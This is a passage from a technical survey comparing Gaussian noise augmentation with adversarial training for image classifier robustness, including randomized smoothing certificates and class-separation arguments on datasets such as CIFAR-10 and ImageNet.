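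At σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy still moves about 0.1 along the direction u, either towards the error or away from it. Only about one copy in 3.5 million moves at least 0.5 towards the error, because that is five standard deviations. A distance of 0.5 is a usual ℓ2 test radius for CIFAR-10. Training for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on 50,000 images draws ten million copies, of which about three would get that far. PGD searches for such a point for every image in every pass.

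This matters little if the boundary is flat, but a great deal if the nearest error lies in a small pocket. Zantedeschi and colleagues used the point about directions to argue for noise instead. They wrote that adversarial training strengthens a classifier in only a few directions, usually one per image, and leaves it easy to fool in the others, while noise explores many directions at once. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

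### Results against single-step attacks

The most favourable early figures for Gaussian augmentation come from Zantedeschi and colleagues, who trained on ten noisy copies of each image. They attacked a small convolutional network with a single-step method that enlarges the perturbation until the prediction changes. The noise-trained network was 73.96% accurate under this attack, against 52.07% for the undefended network and 56.44% after single-step adversarial training. They do not state which of their two datasets these figures are for. The average perturbation needed to change a prediction, as a fraction of the length of the image vector, rose from 0.202 to 0.440.

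These figures overstate the defence because the single-step attack is weak. It left even the undefended network right on more than half of the images. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 74.5% to 0.2% with an iterative attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.03. A single-step attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows a straight line from there, so it misses any error that lies off the line.

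The adversarial training in the comparison was weak for a related reason. A network trained on single-step perturbations can learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to iterative attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It usually appears at larger radii, and the comparison used large ones, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

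Zantedeschi and colleagues did use three stronger attacks (DeepFool, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack), but only as transfers. They computed the adversarial examples on a different, undefended network and then showed them to the defended one. On CIFAR-10, noise training brought no gain in these tests:

| Attack, computed on another network | Undefended | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, ε = 0.1 | 51.55% | 59.96% |
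| Random step, then single-step | 57.22% | 71.93% |
| DeepFool | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| JSMA | 76.85% | 76.45% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.79% | 76.61% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools one network, and that change often has no effect on another. The figures near 77% are therefore probably close to each network's accuracy on clean images. They don't show how well either network would resist an attacker who could compute its gradients.

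### Results against iterative attacks

Ford and colleagues ran that more demanding test, using PGD with 100 steps of size ε/25. On CIFAR-10, noise training helped moderately and adversarial training helped more. On ImageNet, noise training also helped, but no openly available adversarially trained model was robust enough to serve as a comparison. They published these results as charts without exact values.

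Stalder and colleagues tested a more recent network, the small standard image classifier EfficientNet-B0. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs and added Gaussian noise during both training and prediction. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 25.5% under the iterative ℓ∞ attack at 0.03, and from 1.3% to 49.6% under an ℓ2 attack of length 0.51. Clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.5%.

Part of that gain appeared only because noise at prediction time weakened the attack. The network adds different noise each time an attacker computes a gradient, which makes the gradient a less reliable guide. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many noise draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). With EoT, the ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 25.5% to 12.0%. The 49.6% figure for ℓ2 comes from an attack without EoT, so it may also be too high.

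Even so, one would expect training on noise to work better against the ℓ2 attack than the ℓ∞ attack at these radii, because the corners of the ℓ∞ box of radius 0.03 lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1.66 from the image, more than three times the ℓ2 attack's radius.

The same researchers found a larger benefit on Imagenet10, a small set of photographs in ten classes. With stronger noise (a variance of 0.1, or σ of about 0.32), accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 rose from 10.9% to 38.2%. The averaging attack reduced this only to 36.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.9% to 87.4%. Noise training can therefore give real protection on larger images, though this test used half the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

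Adversarial training is still far ahead at 8/255. A fairly small adversarially trained network in the same study kept 58.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the noise-trained network kept 12.0% under the averaging attack. The choice of perturbations explains only part of this gap, because the adversarially trained network also had a different architecture and trained on a million extra generated images.

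### How much the defence depends on data

A shortage of data could explain some of the weakness of noise training. Ford and colleagues' σ = 0.15 classifier was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. The noise came from the same distribution in both, so random directions can't be the whole reason for the drop. Ford and colleagues point out that adversarial training has a similar problem, because robustness on the training images doesn't fully carry over to the test set.

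In their ImageNet results, by contrast, with over a million training images, noise did not widen the gap between training and test accuracy. At σ = 0.4, accuracy was 78.3% on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images, a gap of 13.1 points, compared with 13.5 points for the same model on clean images. Noisy images were hard to classify in both sets.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, created a synthetic dataset called Squiggles. Each image is a 60 by 60 pixel drawing of a random curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program generates the curves, so it can supply practically unlimited images with exact labels. Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network on 66 million images without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of test images correctly, but only 12.86% after a PGD attack of ℓ2 length 0.15.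 When they added noise at σ = 0.08 during training, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

No result on photographs comes close to this, partly because the radius here is so small. Spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.15 changes each pixel by 0.0025, which is less than one grey level. The corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 would be 1.88 from the image, about twelve times as far. If the boundary is flat and σ = 0.08, an image is safe within 0.15 as long as fewer than 3% of its noisy copies are misclassified. A network with this much data can keep the error rate that low for most images. For an image to be safe within 0.30, the rate has to be below about one in 11,000.

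Kindermans and Staats report accuracy at a larger radius only for a version of the dataset with 120 by 120 pixel images. The noise-trained network's accuracy there was 96.50% at a radius of 0.15 and 88.52% at 0.30. These images have four times as many pixels as the smaller ones, so a perturbation of length 0.30 makes the same change per pixel as one of 0.15 on the smaller images. At that change per pixel, accuracy was slightly lower on the larger images, at 88.52% compared with 92.84%. They expect the trend to continue because the space around each image grows very quickly with the number of pixels, and the network needs ever more data to learn how to classify the points in it.

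The experiment partly supports both sides. With enough data, training on random noise removed most of the errors that PGD could find at a small radius, and the remaining errors tended to be on nearly ambiguous curves. But PGD was still much more effective against the noise-trained network than Gaussian noise of the same length, so the direction of the perturbation still mattered.

A comparable test on photographs would train two networks on the same very large set of images, one with noise and the other adversarially. Stalder and colleagues list adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that used up to 500 million generated images, but their only models trained with noise and without adversarial training are the small networks described above.

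### One noise level, and how many noisy images

Some of the weakness comes from training with a fixed σ. Nearly all the noisy copies then lie on a thin shell around the image, and Kireev and colleagues stress that a low average loss on that shell does not guarantee a low loss at points closer to the image.

Training on distant noisy copies of an image may not automatically protect the region near it. In one experiment, researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.05 noise on every image, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network had a higher loss on clean images than on images with noise near the training level. The researchers call this σ-overfitting.

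The remedy is to add noise to only half of the images in each batch. Drawing σ from a range, as Ford and colleagues did, should also help, because the noisy copies then lie at many distances from the originals.

A much smaller share of noisy images is enough for ordinary noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* compares nine shares on CIFAR-10, from none to all of the training images, with ten training runs for each. When 5% of the training images were noisy, accuracy on fully noisy test images rose sharply, and beyond about 10% the curves were nearly flat. As the share grew, clean accuracy stayed almost constant at σ = 0.1 but fell at 0.3 and 0.5. The study tested no adversarial attacks, however, and the 10% figure may not apply to them, because the distance to a flat boundary depends on the rate of rare errors, which can keep falling after average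 accuracy has levelled off.

Training on ImageNet with Gaussian noise reduces clean accuracy only a little, even when the noise is strong. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, a network trained without noise scored 75.9% on clean test images, while networks trained with noise scored 75.5% at σ = 0.1, 74.2% at σ = 0.4 and 72.4% at σ = 0.8.

### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

A training method can have drawbacks that clean accuracy doesn't measure. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies common corruptions to the test images at five strengths. The averages in the first row leave out Gaussian noise, because including it would favour networks trained on it.

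| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Strongest fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Strongest loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

Both defences did badly on fog and low contrast, and noise training did worse than the other. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy in the strongest fog from 51.0% to 39.6%. A plausible reason is that both methods teach a network to ignore small differences between pixel values, and fog and low contrast shrink the differences that show what the object is. People can still make out many of these pictures, so the defence has made the network insensitive to information that it needs.

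On corruptions as a whole, the choice between random and worst-case perturbations depends on their size. Kireev and colleagues tuned each method for its best average on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training in ℓ2 reached 83.4%, Gaussian augmentation 80.5% and ordinary training 74.6%. Adversarial training improved every group of corruptions, while noise made the weather and digital groups worse. But it had this advantage only at small radii. With ℓ∞ training at 1/255, accuracy was 82.7%, and at the usual 8/255 it was 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. (Ford and colleagues saw a gain at 8/255, with a larger network and different training settings.)

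In the same comparison, Kireev and colleagues also trained a network with a direct penalty on the slope of the loss, which is almost equivalent to Gaussian augmentation according to small-noise theory. It reached only 78.3%. They conclude that the slope penalty cannot explain the gains from either noise or adversarial training.

### Choosing the shape of the noise

A trainer can choose a middle course between random and worst-case perturbations by drawing them at random but favouring the directions that most affect the model's output.

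Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes the connection exact. It starts from an identity. The highest loss in a norm ball equals the highest average loss that any probability distribution λ over the ball can produce:

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) = max over λ of the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) when δ is drawn from λ.

Gaussian augmentation fixes the distribution of perturbations in advance, while adversarial training in effect picks the one with the highest average loss for the current network. One such distribution puts all the probability on the single worst point. Robey shows that adversarial training is also equivalent to drawing perturbations from a distribution spread over the ball. In the simplest case, its density at δ is proportional to how far the loss there exceeds a threshold, and is zero where the loss is below it.

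This distribution depends on the loss, so it differs from image to image and changes as the network learns. It is neither Gaussian nor isotropic (equal in all directions). Robey draws from it by taking gradient steps on the loss and adding a little random noise to each step, and PGD is a limiting case of this procedure. The result shows that this distribution is best for reducing the worst-case loss in a fixed ball, but it may not be best for other purposes, such as accuracy on photographs from a noisy sensor.

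Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, directly tested whether the shape of the noise matters, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They passed clean and attacked images through a trained network, recorded how the attack changed the outputs of its second layer, and computed the covariance of those changes, which describes which units change together and by how much. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. Earlier methods had learned the covariance by gradient descent instead of computing it from recorded outputs.

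The comparison kept the total variance of the noise equal and changed only its shape. Under AutoPGD, a self-tuning form of PGD, with ε = 0.16, accuracy was:

- 33% with the full covariance;
- 8% with a different variance for each unit but no correlations;
- 4% with the same variance for every unit;
- 0% without noise.

This is good evidence that direction matters, though only for a small network and simple images. Preble and colleagues do not report an attack that averages over noise draws, so all the figures for noisy networks may be too high.

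However, the useful directions could also be found without an attack. When Preble and colleagues computed the covariance from images with plain Gaussian noise added, the result was almost as good at ε = 0.04 (69% against 72%) and better at ε = 0.18 (33% against 25%). A likely explanation is that a network amplifies random noise most in the directions where it is most sensitive, so noise that starts out equal in all directions has a useful shape by the second layer.

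Shaped noise still did not match adversarial training. Under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1, accuracy was 57% with shaped noise and 74% after PGD training. Plain Gaussian noise on the input generally protected better than noise in the hidden layer against weak and moderate attacks. Combining the two sometimes worked better than either alone, especially against strong attacks.

### Noise alongside adversarial training

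Adversarially trained models top the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the comparison by Stalder and colleagues, the best earlier model without extra processing after training had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It is a very large network trained for 10,000 epochs with 500 million generated images.

In a 2026 CVPR paper, Stalder and colleagues added noise to this approach. Their preprocessor adds Gaussian noise to an image, then smooths it many times with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. The preprocessor runs during both training and prediction, and the network behind it is trained adversarially. Their largest model reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, which they rank second on RobustBench by that attack and third overall.

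They expected noise and filtering to deal with different kinds of error. Noise added at prediction time can move an attacked image out of a thin region of errors, because a random shift will usually land outside it, but it fails when the errors fill a wide region around the image. A filter brings the image back towards its original appearance, which works best when the errors are far from the original. In their small EfficientNet without adversarial training, accuracy under the iterative ℓ∞ attack was 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with both.

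The lead over the earlier record does not survive the attack designed for random defences. With gradients averaged over noise draws, AutoAttack reduced the largest model to 73.00%, below the 73.71% of the earlier model, which adds no noise and therefore needs no such adjustment. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 90.12%. But the comparison with a network of the same size is more favourable to noise:

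| Network, with adversarial training | Without preprocessor, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 (smallest) | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 (largest) | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Under the averaging attack, the gain is 4.1 points for the smallest network and 1.6 for the largest. The largest network trained on a third as many generated images as its counterpart without the preprocessor. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn similar filtering by themselves. They also suspect that the filter hides some gradients from the attacks, because the gains at large radii were smaller under an attack they built to get around it. Some of the remaining improvement may therefore disappear under better attacks.

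### What the training costs

An ordinary training step computes one gradient for each image. Replacing the image with a noisy copy adds only the work of drawing random numbers. Kireev and colleagues found that single-step adversarial training roughly doubles the computation and is as effective as multi-step PGD at small radii. Stalder and colleagues say adversarial training usually takes around nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

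The preprocessor reduces this computation but does not eliminate it. The largest model needed about 35% as much training computation as the earlier record holder. Across different sizes, the method reached a given accuracy under AutoAttack with 15% to 50% of the computation other models used. These reductions would be smaller if the comparison used the averaging attack.

Gaussian augmentation adds little computation only when the noisy copies replace the originals. Zantedeschi and colleagues add ten noisy copies of each image, which makes the training set eleven times as large. For the same number of passes through the data, their method would need more computation than seven-step adversarial training, which computes about eight gradients per image.

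## Guarantees obtained by voting over noisy copies

The robust accuracies so far were all measured using attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. Gaussian noise can also provide a guarantee that no attack can overturn, if the classifier uses noise in prediction as well as in training. This method, called randomized smoothing, first trains a model with Gaussian augmentation. To classify a new image, it makes many noisy copies, runs the model on each and returns the class with the most votes.

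Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for this procedure, and Li and colleagues improved it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the strongest guarantee possible from the vote shares alone.

### The theorem

Let f be the base classifier, the trained model that assigns a class to a single image. Let η be noise drawn from N(0, σ²I), and let δ be the attacker's perturbation. The smoothed classifier g is defined by the vote:

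g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is highest.

Call this class A. Let p_A be its probability under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that

g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used earlier for flat boundaries. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. It still holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

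With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the top class's share of the votes. For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58 in ℓ2. The short formula also holds for more than two classes if all the classes except the top one are treated as a single class, but it can give a smaller radius than the full formula. At σ = 0.25, vote shares of 70% and 10% give 0.23 with the full formula and 0.13 with the short one. Cohen and colleagues use the short formula anyway because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up.

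The short form is the flat-boundary formula with the error rate μ equal to 1 − p. The formula only estimated the distance to f's boundary, but it gives a guaranteed minimum distance to g's boundary, whatever the shape of f's. A small pocket of errors can make f misclassify an input, but too few noisy copies fall inside it to change the vote.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that f assigns class A to a share p of the original cloud. The proof must therefore identify which f consistent with this fact would lose the most votes for A when the cloud moves.

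That f would assign class A to points that are common in the original cloud but rare in the moved one. At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore assigns class A to everything on the near side of a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, and the other class to everything beyond it. (This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.)

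For the near side to hold a share p of the original cloud, the hyperplane must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the cloud moves towards it by ‖δ‖, the share still on the near side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A is guaranteed more than half of the vote exactly when the perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least about 63% of the vote.

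The half-space classifier is a counterexample for any perturbation longer than the certified radius, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier for which the same class wins the vote at every input, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius at one of them.

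### Why the base classifier needs noise in training

The theorem applies however f was trained, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy copies consistently. At σ = 0.25, a noisy CIFAR-10 copy lies about 13.9 from the original, and a model trained on clean images had nothing like it in its training data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier is trained without noise.

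Without voting, the defence works only if training on distant copies improves predictions close to the image. In randomized smoothing, the classifier f only classifies noisy copies like those it trained on, and the theorem derives a guarantee near the image from f's performance on them.

Cross-entropy is a suitable training loss because, as Cohen and colleagues show, minimising it on noisy copies approximately maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that f gives a noisy copy the label of the original input. Training and prediction should also use the same noise level. When Cohen and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 for prediction, base classifiers trained at other levels had lower certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

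A newer approach puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. The denoiser is often a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, so the training on noise happens in the denoiser instead of the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoised images move further from the clean ones as σ grows. They therefore fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, using gradient steps to adjust the noise so that these images were as hard to classify as possible.

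Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the image encoders of multimodal language models in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They average the encoder's output over noisy copies of the image and prove a limit on how much an attack can change the direction of this average. The limit is generally weak for encoders trained without noise, so they add a denoiser here too.

### How sampling estimates p

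Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. Then they draw 100,000 new copies, count how many f assigns to that class, and compute a lower confidence limit with at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p. If the limit is above one half, they substitute it for p in σΦ⁻¹(p) to get the radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

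If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree at σ = 0.25, the lower limit for p is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57, just below the ideal 0.58. If 990 out of 1,000 agree, the radius is only 0.49. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even when all 100,000 agree, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so no image can have a certified radius of 1.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images.

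To speed up certification, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the 1,950 runs of the network in their certification step with a single run and a calibrated test. This weakens the error guarantee, which then holds on average over future images and no longer for each one. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where guarantees must be absolute, and pursues deterministic certificates instead.

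### A larger σ buys radius and costs accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ when p stays fixed, but p usually falls as the noise hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g assigns to their dataset label with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is ordinary accuracy.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
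|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling of 3.8σ. At σ = 1, the classifier gets fewer than half of the images right even without an attack, but it has the highest certified accuracy at radius 1.5.

Larger images ease the trade-off. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so an image with twice the resolution in each direction can take twice the σ and stay equally visible. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius can then double too.

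The best σ also differs from image to image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method certifies it too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. At the same radii, fixed noise without fine-tuning gave 64.4% and 0% with σ = 0.5, and 47.8% and 24.0% with σ = 1. The method is therefore a compromise between the two fixed levels, and it adds about 60% to the computation needed for certification.

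### Adversarial training of the base classifier

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined random noise with worst-case perturbations during training. For each training image, they used PGD or a similar attack to search for a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, then trained f on noisy copies of the perturbed image with the original label.

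The attack has to target the vote, so Salman and colleagues average the probability of the labelled class over several noisy copies and then take the loss of that average. Earlier attacks averaged the losses of the separate copies, which searches for a perturbation that fools f in spite of the noise, and they worked poorly against smoothed classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training of f gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

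Training against the right attack raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Additional data raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 63%. The certificates remain valid even if PGD missed the worst perturbations in training, because the theorem holds for any base classifier f.

### Certified accuracy in 2019 and 2025

Hedayatnia and colleagues reported the best results then known for CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.75 and 1. The table compares their figures with the original ones. Figures at different radii may come from models with different σ.

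| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures for ImageNet come from only 100 test images, so they could easily be off by eight or nine points in either direction. They are also partly due to larger networks, since the system combines an 87-million-parameter classifier with a 552-million-parameter denoiser. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' own comparison, the 2019 method of Salman and colleagues is level with the newer one on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, at 63.4%.

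These radii are small compared with the perturbations allowed in the usual ℓ∞ test. An ℓ2 ball contains the whole 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image only if its radius is at least 1.74. At radius 1.75, Cohen and colleagues certified 10% of test images, and Salman and colleagues certified up to 25%. The adversarially trained networks of Stalder and colleagues classified about 74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack in that box, but without a proof of robustness. Part of this gap arises because the certificate must also cover the many points in the ball that lie outside the box.

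### A proof of constancy and a proof of correctness

The theorem guarantees that the ideal vote g returns the same class at every point in the ball. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sampled copies give a misleading estimate. A vote over a limited number of copies can still abstain near the edge of the ball, where an attacker may be able to make the top two classes nearly tie. The guarantee does not depend on the true label, so a classifier that answered "frog" to every image would have an infinite radius around every image, including those it misclassified.

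In use, the defender sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If that image has a certified radius of 0.58 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original image lies within the radius and would have received the same class. The guarantee does not establish whether that class is right.

Certified accuracy counts only images whose constant prediction matches the dataset's label. For ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08%. The difference of about 14 percentage points presumably comes from images on which the classifier is provably constant but wrong.

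Even then, the match with the dataset is checked only at the centre of the ball. With O again standing for the labelling oracle, correctness throughout the ball needs three things:

1. g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ shorter than R, which the theorem supplies;
2. g(x) = O(x), which comparison with the dataset label supplies if that label is right;
3. O(x + δ) = O(x) for every such δ, which is the label-consistency assumption.

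Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy using the original image's label for the whole ball, so they assume the third step, that the true label does not change within it. Sampling cannot test this assumption, because the votes come from f and not from people. If the true label changes somewhere in the ball, the first two steps prove that the classifier is wrong there. In one case, people disagreed with a certified MNIST model's predictions on altered digits inside its certified ball.

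Randomized smoothing relies on two versions of the assumption that nearby inputs share a label, and the consequences differ when each fails. Training needs almost every noisy copy to keep its label, at a distance of about 13.9 for σ = 0.25. If many copies become unreadable, the classifier f learns less, p falls and the radius shrinks, but the certificate is still valid. The claim that the predictions are correct needs every point within the much smaller certified radius to keep its label, and a failure there does not shrink the radius.

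The second requirement becomes harder to meet as the certified radius grows. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can change one pixel by 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 each or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. At radius 3, the largest in the table, a perturbation could change 1,000 pixels by 24 each.

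## The case that all points in the ball share a label

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy measure correctness only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball. The best-known argument that it does is based on distances between images. If the most similar cat and dog images in a dataset are much further apart than an attacker can move either one, a small change cannot turn one into the other.

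Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances and proved a theorem about them. They call a data distribution r-separated if examples of different classes always lie at least 2r apart. Balls of any radius below r around two such examples then cannot overlap. If they did, the label-consistency assumption would contradict itself, because a point in both a cat's ball and a dog's ball would have to keep both labels.

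### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest such distance in each dataset is the measured 2r, so half of it is the figure to compare with an attack radius. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine broad classes).

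| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes (2r) | Half of it (r) | Attack radius ε | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

In all four datasets, r is larger than the attack radius. On MNIST, r also narrowly exceeds the larger radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The distance between classes is slightly larger between test and training images than among training images. The minimum distance also describes only the closest pair. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.479, more than twice the minimum.

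The SVHN figure leaves out three bad examples among 73,257. One image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three images that each appear as both a cat and a dog, and two very noisy ones. These look like labelling mistakes, so removing them is reasonable, but the separation is then a property of the cleaned data.

The margin shrinks with more classes. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a minimum distance of 0.067 between differently labelled images in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs. Half of that is 0.034, barely above the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031.

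The classes are well separated in ℓ2 too. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) takes 5,000 training images from each of two classes and checks which ℓ2 balls around them overlap. Overlaps between the classes don't force a classifier to make errors until the radius reaches about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10, where a usual test radius is 0.5. Noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1 lie more than 4.0 from their originals, but a copy would have to move 4.0, or forty standard deviations, directly towards an image 8.0 away before it was closer to that image than to its original.

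### A classifier that is accurate and robust

Yang and colleagues use separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The classifier assigns any input to the class whose set of possible inputs is nearest.

Suppose that x belongs to class A and an attacker moves it to x′, less than r away. The distance from x′ to class A is less than r, because x is itself a member of A. Let z be any member of another class. It lies at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality

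dist(x′, z) ≥ dist(x, z) − dist(x, x′) > 2r − r = r.

Class A is therefore still the nearest, and the classifier returns A. It is right on every input that can occur, and its answer stays the same at every point less than r away. (At exactly r, two classes can tie.)

The classifier also doesn't need steep slopes, because moving the input changes its distance to a class by at most the distance moved. Yang and colleagues divide the distances to the classes by r, which gives a function that changes by at most 1/r per unit the input moves.

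The proof doesn't show that a neural network can compute such a function, so the researchers tested this by training standard networks on the training and test images together. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on clean images and 99.99% under attack at radius 0.031. Because it had trained on the test labels, these results don't measure performance on new images, but they show that an ordinary network can learn to correctly label both the images and points in the balls around them.

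### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss can be unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label except when a rare random flip reverses it. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean m in one class and −m in the other. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of enough of them is almost always right, so the most accurate classifiers rely on them. Those classifiers fail against an attacker who can shift every feature by 2m, because the attacker can give the weak features of one class the distribution they have in the other.

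Yang and colleagues reply that these classes are not r-separated, because Gaussian tails extend without limit and so the classes overlap. The result also requires an attack radius of at least 2m, the full distance between the class means, whereas the radii used on image datasets are less than half the distance between the closest examples. They conclude that the example gives no reason to expect an unavoidable loss on images.

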